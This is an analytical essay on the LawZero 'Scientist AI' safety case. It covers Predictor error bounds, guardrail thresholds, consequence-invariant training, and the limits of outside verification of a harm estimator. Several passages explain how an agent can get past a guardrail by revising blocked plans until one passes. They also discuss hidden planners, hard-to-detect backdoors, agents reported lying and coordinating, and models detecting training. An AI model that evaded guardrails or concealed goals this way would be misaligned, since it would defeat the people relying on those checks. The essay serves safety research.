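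Proposition 4.14 of the safety case states that the Predictor has epistemic caution. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use (Assumption 4.13). More precisely, the share of queries with an error above a limit $\delta_t$ shrinks to zero over training, and so does $\delta_t$ itself. In any failure at level $\rho$, the Predictor's answer is more than $\rho/2$ away from the posterior. Once $\delta_t$ is below $\rho/2$, every failure therefore has an error above $\delta_t$, so the share of queries that fail also shrinks to zero.

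The 2026 argument assumes the convergence that the 2025 paper argued for. The researchers still support it by requiring the loss to have a single minimum, which, as before, doesn't ensure that training reaches that minimum.

The assumption also depends on who chooses the queries. If the Predictor guards another AI system, that system's proposals are the queries. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous proposal in 1,000, independently each time. An agent that keeps revising a dangerous plan then has a 63% chance of getting a version through within 1,000 attempts. The researchers exclude adversarial queries from their argument.

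According to Remark 4.15, a Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare queries, much as an established scientific theory can fail when an experiment tests untried conditions. More training makes such queries rarer but gives no assurance about any particular one.

### A margin that holds for most queries

A guardrail can allow for an error of known size. If the Predictor's answer is within $\delta$ of the posterior and the harm limit is $h$, then

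$$Q<h-\delta\quad\text{implies}\quad P_n<h$$

In practice, Claim 4.18 helps set the guardrail's threshold. With $\delta=0.02$ and a harm limit of 0.05, the guardrail should accept only estimates below 0.03. If the estimate is 0.029, the posterior is at most 0.049.

The margin makes the guardrail more cautious than it needs to be. It may reject an action whose exact harm probability is only 0.01, because the estimate could be 0.03. If $\delta$ were 0.05 or more, no estimate could pass. With the limit of 0.001 in the earlier example, $\delta$ would have to be below 0.001 for any estimate to pass.

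A more serious weakness is that the claim doesn't require the error to be within $\delta$ on every query. It allows a small probability $\beta$ of a larger error, and $\beta$ is an average over all queries. Suppose the error exceeds 0.02 on at most 0.1% of queries, and 0.05% of queries are dangerous, meaning that the exact harm probability is above 0.05. In a million queries, up to 1,000 may have a large error, and 500 are dangerous. The guardrail could pass all 500 and the bound would still be true. In general,

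$$\text{share of dangerous queries misjudged}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{\text{share of queries that are dangerous}}$$

Here the right side is 2, so the bound sets no limit. $\beta$ would have to be 0.0005%, or five queries in a million, to ensure that the guardrail misjudges at most 1% of the dangerous queries.

Large errors could easily be concentrated on the dangerous queries, because these are rare and so contribute little to the training loss. Requiring a minimum weight for questions about harm helps only partly. Suppose these questions make up 1% of the training examples, one in 1,000 of them involves an unusual hazard, and the Predictor answers 0.001 on every question about an unusual hazard when the posterior is 0.5. If the loss is a KL divergence from the posterior, the loss on each of these questions is 2.8 nats, but together they raise the average loss by less than 0.00003 nats.

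The safety case includes no estimate of $\delta$ for a network of a given size after a given amount of training. The researchers treat corrections for finite data and finite computation as out of scope and leave quantifying the resulting uncertainty to future work. Someone would have to estimate $\delta$ by testing the finished network.

In response to the objection that exact inference is intractable, Appendix C.2 states that the accuracy guarantees are asymptotic, that averaging over the Explainer's proposals reduces the error, and that a guardrail should abstain when uncertainty is large. This is reasonable advice for errors the system can detect. But averaging helps only if the proposals include the explanation that matters. If that explanation appears in one set of proposals in 10,000, the chance of finding it in 100 sets is only about 1%. Abstaining doesn't help with a missed hazard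 like theory B, because the Predictor's answer shows little uncertainty.

The researchers also suggest asking the Predictor about the posterior itself. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 0.05" is either true or false given the data and the prior, even if nobody can tell whether harm will occur. Any doubt in the Predictor's answer would be computational uncertainty. Asking this could reveal errors in difficult calculations, but it is less likely to reveal a missed theory, because the same network answers both the question about harm and the question about the posterior.

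### What the guardrail compares

LawZero illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% probability. Before releasing this number, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a designated harm is with and without the release. Releasing the number has a 30% chance of causing the harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

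The formal rule uses log odds. If the Predictor gives harm a probability of $h_1$ with the answer released and $h_0$ with the answer withheld, the guardrail computes

$$\Delta=\max\left(0,\ \ln\frac{h_1}{1-h_1}-\ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\right)$$

and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ is at least a threshold $\alpha$.

The error margin from the accuracy argument is too loose for this rule when harm is rare. Suppose releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.02, which increases the odds twentyfold and the log odds by 3.0. A Predictor that gives 0.001 whether or not the answer is released is off by at most 0.019, within the 0.02 limit, but its estimates show no increase. Near a probability of 0.001, keeping the error in the log odds to about 0.1 requires keeping the error in the probability to about 0.0001.

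In the 2026 safety argument, a Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log odds of harm by more than a chosen $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. With $A_{\text{safe}}=1$ and a background probability of 0.1%, the total risk may rise to 0.27%. This risk is defined under the exact posterior, so nobody can check directly whether a given large network is dangerous.

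Even the exact posterior could be dangerous in this sense, because small risks add up, as they did with the slot machine. If 100 released answers each raise the log odds by 0.05 and the effects add, a background risk of 0.1% becomes about 13%. The researchers say developers must check or assume for each deployment that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within $A_{\text{safe}}$.

Appendix A shows that, given that condition and convergence, the guarded system becomes safe in the limit. The argument also requires that no answer fall exactly at the threshold. The exact guardrail would withhold such an answer, but a Predictor whose estimates approach the threshold from below would release it at every step of training. The researchers offer this argument as a fallback for readers who reject their main theorem. Like any asymptotic guarantee, it doesn't cover a network whose training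 has stopped.

### Training without regard to consequences

The main theorem is meant to address hidden goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes recent incidents in which AI agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he summed up his alternative as making AI safe by building honesty into it.

A Predictor that earned a reward whenever its forecasts came true might learn to influence events. LawZero illustrates this with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. The researchers therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the training signal depends on what happens when someone uses the Predictor's answers. *The Scientist AI*, an earlier non-technical overview from LawZero, lists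 this as one of the design's two key ingredients, along with the separation of facts from claims.

In practice, the dataset stays fixed during a training run, and developers choose between saved versions of the network using only that dataset. A developer who kept whichever version had the fewest errors after deployment would break the rule. The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. If people later observe such consequences, developers can add them as ordinary records to the dataset for a future run.

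The formal definition of consequence invariance involves swapping possible futures that are equally probable under the prior while keeping the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. The researchers prove that the exact posterior doesn't change under such swaps.

They illustrate the definition with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, where the published forecast influences the direction. Swapping up and down leaves this world unchanged, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat the two directions symmetrically. It cannot push the number towards +10 from every starting point, because it would have to push equally towards −10 from the mirrored points. But it could push the number towards 0, since 0 is its own mirror image. The researchers acknowledge that the protection's strength depends on how many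 such symmetries exist, which they do not analyse.

A forum commenter on the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues objected that calling a system a classifier doesn't make it harmless. A network that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone plays the moves it rates highest. The researchers largely accept this in the 2026 safety case. They say that a system that acts on the Predictor's answers may be agentic, and claim only that dangerous goals are unlikely to arise inside the Predictor.

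### Counting dangerous networks at each level of loss

Two networks with the same loss can make very different mistakes. One may be slightly wrong about everything, and the other wrong only about the dangers of a particular chemical. The main theorem sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss and asks what fraction of each band is dangerous. It depends on two numbers:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, among networks with random initial weights.
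- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within any band, at any step.

Let $\nu_t$ be the distribution of networks after $t$ training steps, given the randomness in the initial weights and in training. With $A$ for the set of dangerous Predictors and $B$ for a band,

$$\begin{aligned}
\nu_t(A)&=\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(A\mid B)\\
&\le\sum_B\nu_t(B)\,C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(A\mid B) &&\text{by the definition of } C_{\text{bad}}\\
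&\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} &&\text{by the definition of } R_{\text{shell}}
\end{aligned}$$

A made-up case with three bands shows how the bound works:

| Loss band | Dangerous per million at the start | Factor from training | Dangerous per million after training | Share of trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Middle | 4 | 10 | 40 | 10% |
| Low | 2 | 50 | 100 | 90% |

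The actual probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is 94 in a million. The theorem's bound is the worst fraction times the worst factor, or 4 × 50 = 200 in a million.

The bound holds at every training step, even when the loss is high or the Predictor is far from the posterior. So if both numbers are small enough, it answers the objection that a developer might stop training at a bad moment. Earlier versions of the convergence argument could not answer that objection.

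The answer covers coordinated deception much better than honest mistakes. The theorem applies to both, because the definition of a dangerous Predictor doesn't depend on intentions. But the researchers argue that dangerous Predictors are rare only for harms that require many errors to occur together. Suppose instead that any one of 500 possible errors would cause a disaster, and that each network makes each error with an independent probability of 1%. Then about 99% of networks are dangerous and the bound is useless. LawZero accordingly says that the argument doesn't cover "one-off honest mistakes". The guardrail in the earlier example made this kind of mistake when it missed theory B and approved a single harmful action.

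### Why the researchers expect both numbers to be small

Their example for $R_{\text{shell}}$ is a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users. The harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges 100 conversation turns for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

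Appendix B replaces this calculation with a geometric one. It treats a network's errors as an arrow in a space with $d$ dimensions, roughly one for each possible query. A harmful plan needs errors in $m$ of these dimensions. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those $m$ dimensions contain on average a share $m/d$ of its squared length. The probability that they contain at least a larger share $v$ is at most

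$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

Suppose the average share is 1% and a network is dangerous once the share reaches 5%. The result then depends enormously on the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions in total | Dimensions needed for harm | Dangerous fraction, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁹⁶⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.000000001 |
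| 100 | 1 | 0.13 |

The full bound in the appendix also has terms for the number of different harmful patterns, any bias in the initial weights, and the effect of training.

For $C_{\text{bad}}$, the researchers argue that consequence-invariant training gives the optimizer no information about which networks are dangerous. Training could favour dangerous networks only by accident, if danger happened to correlate with something that affects training, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss. The researchers expect any such effect to grow with the number of errors the harm requires, not with the far larger number of possible queries.

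The researchers apply the same reasoning to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a network to report what it has learned internally. The Predictor's weights might contain a hidden planner whose knowledge never appears in the Predictor's explanations. The researchers argue that such a planner would have to either show up in the explanations or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and the theorem covers such patterns. They acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem.

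### Coordinated errors without a goal

One network with one set of weights produces all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, and this shared computation makes the errors correlated. They seem nearly impossible only because the calculation treats them as independent events. A Predictor that never learned that long conversations can make people dependent on a chatbot would misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If one network in 1,000 has this fault, at least one in 1,000 is dangerous, however many turns the harm requires.

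In the geometric version, a shared cause reduces the effective number of dimensions, which moves the result towards the bottom row of the table. The researchers acknowledge that the sparsity can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes. The Predictor's failure to detect a rare hazard is such an error, since it hardly affects the average loss.

The guardrail's rule provides another example, because it relies on the Predictor giving different probabilities of harm with and without the release of an answer. A Predictor might have learned a great deal of chemistry but not yet how its answers affect people. It would then give the same probability in both cases, so $\Delta$ would be zero and the guardrail would release every answer for any $\alpha$ above zero. The missing skill would push all its errors in the same direction, without any hidden plan.

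Training on questions about harm should eventually teach the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm. But the theorem is supposed to hold at every training step, even if developers stop too early. The researchers suggest that starting training with all probabilities near 50% would counteract dangerous underestimates. This would help a guardrail that blocks whenever the probability of harm exceeds a fixed limit, but not one that looks for an increase in that probability, because the increase is zero when both estimates are 50%.

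The stuck networks that Olischläger and colleagues describe suggest that $C_{\text{bad}}$ may not be small either. Among all networks with a certain loss, very few return the prior for one unknown and get everything else right. Training can still end at one of them, although the training signal doesn't reward that pattern. If the unknown is whether an action causes harm, and harm is rare under the prior, the network will underestimate the danger whenever the evidence points to harm. These networks show that the lack of a direct signal is a weak reason to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small, but they are of a different kind from a Scientist AI, so they don't show that its $C_{\text{bad}}$ is large.

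A tiny $R_{\text{shell}}$ doesn't by itself show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network. If the dangerous fraction starts at 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, training would have to multiply it by 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸ to reach 1%, but training routinely produces networks that random weights would almost never give. For example, a network that guesses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹ of answering 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, while a trained one may do so almost every time. Comparing only networks with equal loss removes the effect of the general gain in accuracy, but not the effect of any other regularity that training favours.

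### What anyone has measured

The researchers say that neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be computed directly in practice. They propose tests that could refute the claim that these numbers are small. One test is to search for dangerous Predictors within a narrow loss band, especially one where trained networks tend to end up. Finding many of them would count against a small $R_{\text{shell}}$. Another test is to check whether gradients or other quantities visible to the optimizer can predict which networks in a band are dangerous. They accept that a failed search would not certify anything.

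Even these tests are difficult. Random initial weights almost never produce a network with a low loss, so sampling them gives no information about the loss bands where training ends. The researchers mention methods from statistical physics that might sample those bands. A tester would also need to recognize a dangerous Predictor without the exact posterior, and would probably have to use a small problem or a substitute definition of danger.

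An outside examiner is in a worse position because the theorem concerns the range of networks that training might produce, and the examiner has only one. Even an examiner who could retrain the Predictor from scratch and reliably recognize a dangerous one would need 299 independent runs without a dangerous result to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of one is below 1%. For one in a million, it would take about three million such runs. The examiner would also need the training code and the record of how developers chose between saved versions, because the researchers say that consequence-invariance is difficult to certify from the network's behaviour.

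In its statement, LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". It says the team proposes experiments to test those assumptions, but reports no results. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

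In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no trained Predictor and no measurement of one. The one experiment it described tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activations at a chosen sentence, by blanking some out or adding random noise, then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models could often answer with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model could use traces of such disturbances to tell that it is in training. This is relevant to the worry that a model might behave differently when nobody is testing it, but the experiment doesn't provide a value for $\delta$, $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$.

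Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, and an employee envisions working with companies such as Cohere to build LawZero's methods into their systems.

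A product of this kind might not be the Predictor that the safety case describes. The researchers specify that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, although they say experiments that do could provide useful evidence. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, $R_{\text{shell}}$ has to describe pretrained networks instead of random ones. Those networks have already learned to imitate human writing, including its deceptions, so the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare at the start of training would need a new justification.

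## Checking a finished harm estimator from outside

Suppose a company sells a frozen network that reads a description of a situation and a proposed action and returns a probability of harm. Its guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above 0.001. An outside examiner must decide whether to approve the product. The most serious error is an unsafe pass, where the network's estimate is below 0.001 but the exact posterior probability is above 0.001. How well the examiner can limit such errors depends on what the company provides. It may only answer queries, or it may also hand over the prior and likelihood, then a simulator, and finally the weights and training records.

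### Questions and answers only

If the network makes an unsafe pass on a fraction $r$ of all questions, it gets through $n$ random tests without one with probability $(1-r)^n$. The examiner can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $r$ for which this is below 5%:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

So 3,000 tests without an error limit the error rate to one in 1,000, and a limit of one in a million takes three million tests. A single error among the three million would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million. (The same arithmetic limits how often the Predictor's error exceeds the margin δ.)

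Like the Predictor's error bound, this limit applies to the average over all questions and may not hold for the few dangerous ones. To put a limit of one in a million on the share of dangerous actions that pass, the examiner would need three million test cases, all of them dangerous.

Each test also needs the exact posterior probability, which nobody can calculate for realistic questions. The examiner could instead wait to see whether harm follows, but this compares the network's estimates with actual outcomes, not with the posterior. It also takes many cases. If 3,000 similar actions cause no harm, their average risk is probably below 0.001, but the risk of any one of them could be much higher.

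In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. That is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of such a record, and the 95% upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles. They add that the conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

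### An agent that searches for a pass

The 3/n limit assumes that the questions asked in use resemble the random test questions. An AI agent behind the guardrail breaks this assumption if it revises each blocked plan until one passes.

Even if the network passes only one dangerous plan in a million, an agent that tries ten million independent variants has a 99.995% chance of getting at least one through. If only dangerous plans can accomplish the agent's task, every plan it carries out for that task is one the guardrail should have blocked, even though the guardrail's error rate on random dangerous plans is one in a million.

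Limiting the agent to 100 attempts would cut the chance to 0.01% if the attempts were like random draws, but an agent that learns from refusals does better than random. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured how much a search can help. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, on positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. The program rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.75 for 0.01% of random positions. When a genetic algorithm chose the positions, the share rose to between 0.08% and 0.2% across three runs. The search found fewer small discrepancies than random sampling did, so the random tests were a poor guide to how often a search would find severe ones.

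The examiner can run such a search too, and every unsafe pass it finds is useful evidence. If it finds none, a better search may still find one. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

### Answers that contradict each other

An examiner who doesn't know the right answers can still check whether the network's answers are consistent with each other. For example, the probability of harm within a week cannot exceed the probability of harm within a month. If the network gives 0.004 for the week and 0.001 for the month, at least one of those answers is wrong by 0.0015 or more. Likewise, if two answers should be equal but differ by $v$, at least one is wrong by $v/2$ or more, although the examiner can't tell which.

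Fluri and colleagues applied this idea to forecasts by GPT-4, then a leading language model. They asked for the probabilities of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of the pairs. They also tested Bayes's rule, which connects four separate answers, and 58.8% of the question sets had violations above 0.2 on the researchers' scale. These figures are too old to describe current models, but the method doesn't depend on the model.

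The researchers also prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations for opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who knows which checks the examiner will run could therefore train the network to pass them without making its answers more coherent in general.

Even perfect coherence would not reveal a missed theory. Take the network that overlooked theory B, and suppose it gives B a probability of exactly zero and handles every other theory correctly. Its distribution is

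$$q(z\mid x)=\frac{p(z)\,p(x\mid z)}{\sum_{z'\neq B}p(z')\,p(x\mid z')}\qquad\text{for } z\neq B$$

This is the exact posterior for a different prior that gives B no probability. All the network's answers obey the laws of probability, so it passes every coherence check. Fluri and colleagues list such false negatives among the limitations of their method. Passing every coherence check therefore doesn't prove that a network is accurate, although failing one does prove that it is inaccurate.

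### With the prior and the likelihood

If the company provides the prior and the likelihood, the examiner can multiply them for any hypothesis. This exposes the network's error on theory B if the examiner thinks of B. Showing that no theory like B exists is much harder.

Suppose each hypothesis has 100 yes-or-no parts, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) hypotheses, and one of them holds half of the posterior probability. If nothing about the others indicates where it is, the examiner can only guess. A trillion random probes have about a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of finding it. A computer that tests a billion hypotheses per second would finish the trillion probes in 17 minutes, but would need about 20 trillion years to test half of the hypotheses.

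The examiner doesn't have to test every hypothesis if there is some other way to limit the evidence, which is the sum of all the products. Let $S$ be the total product of the hypotheses that the examiner has found to be harmless, and $U$ an upper limit on the evidence. The harmless hypotheses then have a posterior probability of at least $S/U$, so

$$\text{probability of harm}\;\le\;1-\frac{S}{U}$$

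The result depends on the difference between $\ln U$ and $\ln S$:

| Difference in nats | Highest possible probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% |

To confirm that an action meets the guardrail's limit of 0.001, the examiner would have to know the evidence to within about a tenth of a percent. A lower bound on the evidence is easy to improve, because every hypothesis the examiner finds adds to it. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) explains that an upper bound is harder because it requires showing that no probability is left anywhere else.

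The examiner can also judge whether the prior and the data are reasonable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) notes that someone could design the prior or the data collection so that even the exact posterior leads to harmful outcomes, but leaves this problem outside its argument. A frozen network's answers would not reveal the designer's bias, since even a perfectly trained network would reproduce it.

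### With a simulator

A simulator lets the examiner run calibration tests and compute importance weights. A network that ignores the data can still pass the calibration tests, and the importance weights can miss a region that the network never samples. The simulator also provides exact posterior draws for simulated data. Cremer and colleagues used such draws to check their measurements of image autoencoders.

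That check was a form of bidirectional Monte Carlo, which Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams introduced to bound the evidence from above and below. It runs annealing chains forwards from the prior and backwards from an exact posterior draw. A forward chain's weight equals the evidence on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, and by Markov's inequality the probability that it is more than $b$ nats too high is below $e^{-b}$, or less than 0.7% for 5 nats. A backward chain's weight averages to the reciprocal of the evidence, so the same argument gives an upper bound. More computation brings the two bounds together, and the researchers treat the evidence as known once the bounds are within about 1 nat of each other. By the table above, that is precise enough for comparing models but far from precise enough for a harm limit of 0.001.

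Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, prove that the distance between the limits is on average at least as large as the symmetric KL divergence between the forward chain's samples and the posterior. The same idea works for a frozen network $q$ that gives probabilities for hypotheses as well as for harm. With the importance weight $w=p(z)\,p(x\mid z)/q(z\mid x)$,

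$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[\ln w]&=\ln p(x)+\mathrm{KL}(p,q) &&\text{for exact draws from the posterior}\\
\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\ln w]&=\ln p(x)-\mathrm{KL}(q,p) &&\text{for draws from the network}
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the unknown evidence and leaves the symmetric KL, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For the network that outputs 50% after three heads, the averages are −1.147 and −1.263, so the symmetric KL is 0.116 nats.

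The exact draws can expose missed modes because they don't come from the network. A theory with a posterior probability of 0.01 accounts for about one in 100 of these draws, so the examiner needs 299 simulated situations of the relevant kind for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If only one simulated situation in 10,000 is of that kind, the examiner needs about three million simulations. For the Scientist AI, simulation from the prior would be even less efficient, because a prior that halves with each extra bit of a theory's length favours short theories that don't resemble the real world.

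This method works only on simulated data. In 2015, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams knew of no way to get an accurate upper limit for real data. The 2016 paper proposes a partial solution called BREAD. The user fits the model's general settings to the real data, simulates new data from those settings, measures the inference error on the simulated data, and checks that the algorithm behaves similarly on both. This is a sensible test of the sampler, but it can miss the error the examiner is looking for. If the fit to the real data has settled on theory A, the simulated data will come from a world in which theory A is true, so the network will do well on them and the examiner will learn nothing about theory B.

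### With the weights and training records

The weights let the examiner compute the network's probability for any hypothesis, if it assigns one. Total variation distance then becomes an average over the network's own draws:

$$\text{total variation}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each term is between 0 and 1, so about 18,500 draws give the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many hypotheses there are. The formula also accounts for hypotheses that the draws miss. For example, the earlier sampler that gives one of two equally probable hypotheses a probability of only 10⁻⁹ almost always draws the other, for which $p/q$ is 0.5, so the formula gives the correct distance of 0.5.

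But the examiner has to know $p(z\mid x)$ exactly, which requires the evidence. An estimate of the evidence from the same draws would be half the true value, so $p/q$ would come out as 1 and the distance as zero. Full access to the weights therefore doesn't solve the problem the examiner had with only the prior and likelihood. The coverage ratio of a GFlowNet stays unknown for the same reason.

Weights are more useful for finding errors. Fluri and colleagues tested a language model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact seldom changed the prediction, but when they used the model's internals to find the most influential fact and reworded it, half of the "no violation" predictions changed. Even the weights may not reveal a deliberate flaw, though. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a developer can build in a hidden trigger for bad behaviour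 (a backdoor) that is cryptographically hard to detect.

Training records show which hazards appeared in the network's training data. The network's answer about a hazard that never appeared is an extrapolation, so the examiner can concentrate tests there. Even if a hazard appeared 1,000 times, the records don't show how well the network learned about it.

### What the hardness results rule out

In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) restate their 1993 theorem that even approximating a conditional probability in a network of connected variables is NP-hard. A better algorithm is therefore unlikely, in general, to make the examiner's task easy by calculating the posterior.

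A logic puzzle shows why. Suppose each of the puzzle's yes-or-no variables has a prior probability of 1/2, the data are that all the puzzle's rules hold, and a fast method can estimate any posterior probability to within 0.49. If it estimates the probability that the first variable is "yes" at above 0.5, the exact probability is above zero, so some solution has "yes" there. Otherwise the exact probability is below 1, so some solution has "no". We can fix the variable accordingly and repeat for the next one, which finds a solution, if there is one, after one estimate per variable. The method could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which few experts believe is possible. Yet an error limit of 0.49 is only slightly stricter than the 0.5 guaranteed by always answering 0.5.

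The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular network is inaccurate or that a particular question about harm is hard. Real problems have patterns that puzzles of this kind may lack, which is why a GFlowNet could predict the rewards of cells it had never visited. Dagum and Luby note that the result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, and they give an approximation algorithm for networks without them. But safety problems often contain near-certainties, such as an interlock that almost never opens while the machine is running. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, add that simulation methods also have difficulty with answers close to zero, and a guardrail needs to be accurate for those answers.

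Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can sample efficiently from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot compute efficiently. A network could therefore produce explanations in the right proportions even if nobody could calculate those proportions to check them.

Suppose an examiner knows the correct distribution over $N$ objects completely but receives only samples from the network. Telling whether the network samples from that distribution exactly or is off by a total variation distance of at least $\epsilon$ then takes about $\sqrt{N}/\epsilon^2$ samples in the worst case. The square root arises because the test relies on repeated samples. A sampler that uses only half of $N$ equally probable objects repeats itself twice as often as a correct one, but with far fewer than $\sqrt{N}$ samples, neither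 is likely to repeat anything. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the test takes roughly 17,000 samples for the 29,281 graphs on five variables, and roughly 10¹⁷ for 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses.

No trained network is exact, so it is more useful to check whether the network is close enough, but this takes many more samples than checking for an exact match. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower limit on the number of samples, proportional to $N/\ln N$, for telling distributions close to uniform from those far from it. For 2¹⁰⁰ objects, that is about 10²⁸ samples. These are worst-case results, for probability spread evenly over many objects. A posterior concentrated on 50 theories would take far fewer samples to check if the examiner knew which 50.

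### Intervals and retraining

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee from a finite number of test cases, but a lower failure rate requires more cases. The examiner collects 999 cases with known answers, records the network's error on each, and puts an interval around each new answer that extends by the largest error in both directions. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, each of the 1,000 cases is equally likely to have the largest error, so the interval contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 99.9%. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a million, the examiner needs 999,999 cases.

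If the known answers are observed outcomes, a useless network can satisfy the guarantee. When harm follows 0.05% of actions, a network that always predicts "no harm" is right 99.95% of the time but misses every harmful action. The examiner can fix this with a separate set of harmful cases, but must then find 999 of them. The guarantee also fails once an agent starts choosing the questions, because new cases no longer come from the same source as the earlier ones.

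An examiner can retrain the network independently several times and compare the results. If two networks output 0.01 and 0.05, at least one is wrong by 0.02 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence that the networks are accurate, as Hülskamp and colleagues found when they separated the networks' disagreement from their shared error. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams report that even very different algorithms sometimes give almost the same estimate of the marginal likelihood with high confidence when all of them are far from the true value.

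### Letting an untrusted developer prove its claim

The developer has far more computing power than the examiner, but also a reason to exaggerate. Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, study how a verifier with few samples from a distribution can learn about it by questioning a powerful prover who may lie. In a valid protocol, if the prover's claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3, and if it is false, no strategy convinces the verifier with probability above 1/3. Repeating the protocol makes both kinds of error rarer.

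According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), measuring a distribution's entropy or its distance from uniform takes close to $N$ samples without help. A verifier using Herman and Rothblum's two-message protocol needs only about $\sqrt{N}$.

For some claims, no prover can further reduce the number of samples the examiner needs. Suppose a developer claims that a sampler is exactly uniform. An honest prover's replies depend only on the uniform distribution, which the examiner already knows, so the examiner could work out the replies alone. A protocol that used fewer than about $\sqrt{N}$ samples could therefore be turned into a test that used equally few samples and no prover, and no such test exists. The same argument applies to any target that the examiner knows completely.

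Canonne and colleagues show that a prover can convince a verifier of the opposite, that a distribution is far from uniform, with a constant number of samples, however large $N$ is. In a simple game that does this, the verifier secretly flips a coin to decide whether to draw an object from the sampler or uniformly, then asks the prover which it was. A capable prover is right 95% of the time if the total variation distance is 0.9, but no prover can be right more than 55% of the time if it is 0.1. In a summary of Chiesa and Gur's results, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich notes that interactive proofs can save exponentially many samples, but only if the verifier has private randomness, such as this secret coin flip.

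So a critic can prove with little work that a network is wrong, but a developer has no similarly easy way to prove it right. For a harm estimator, the critic's proof may be just a description of theory B, which the examiner can check with the prior and likelihood. The examiner could therefore offer a reward for missed theories, though a year without a claim would show only that nobody who wanted the reward had found one.

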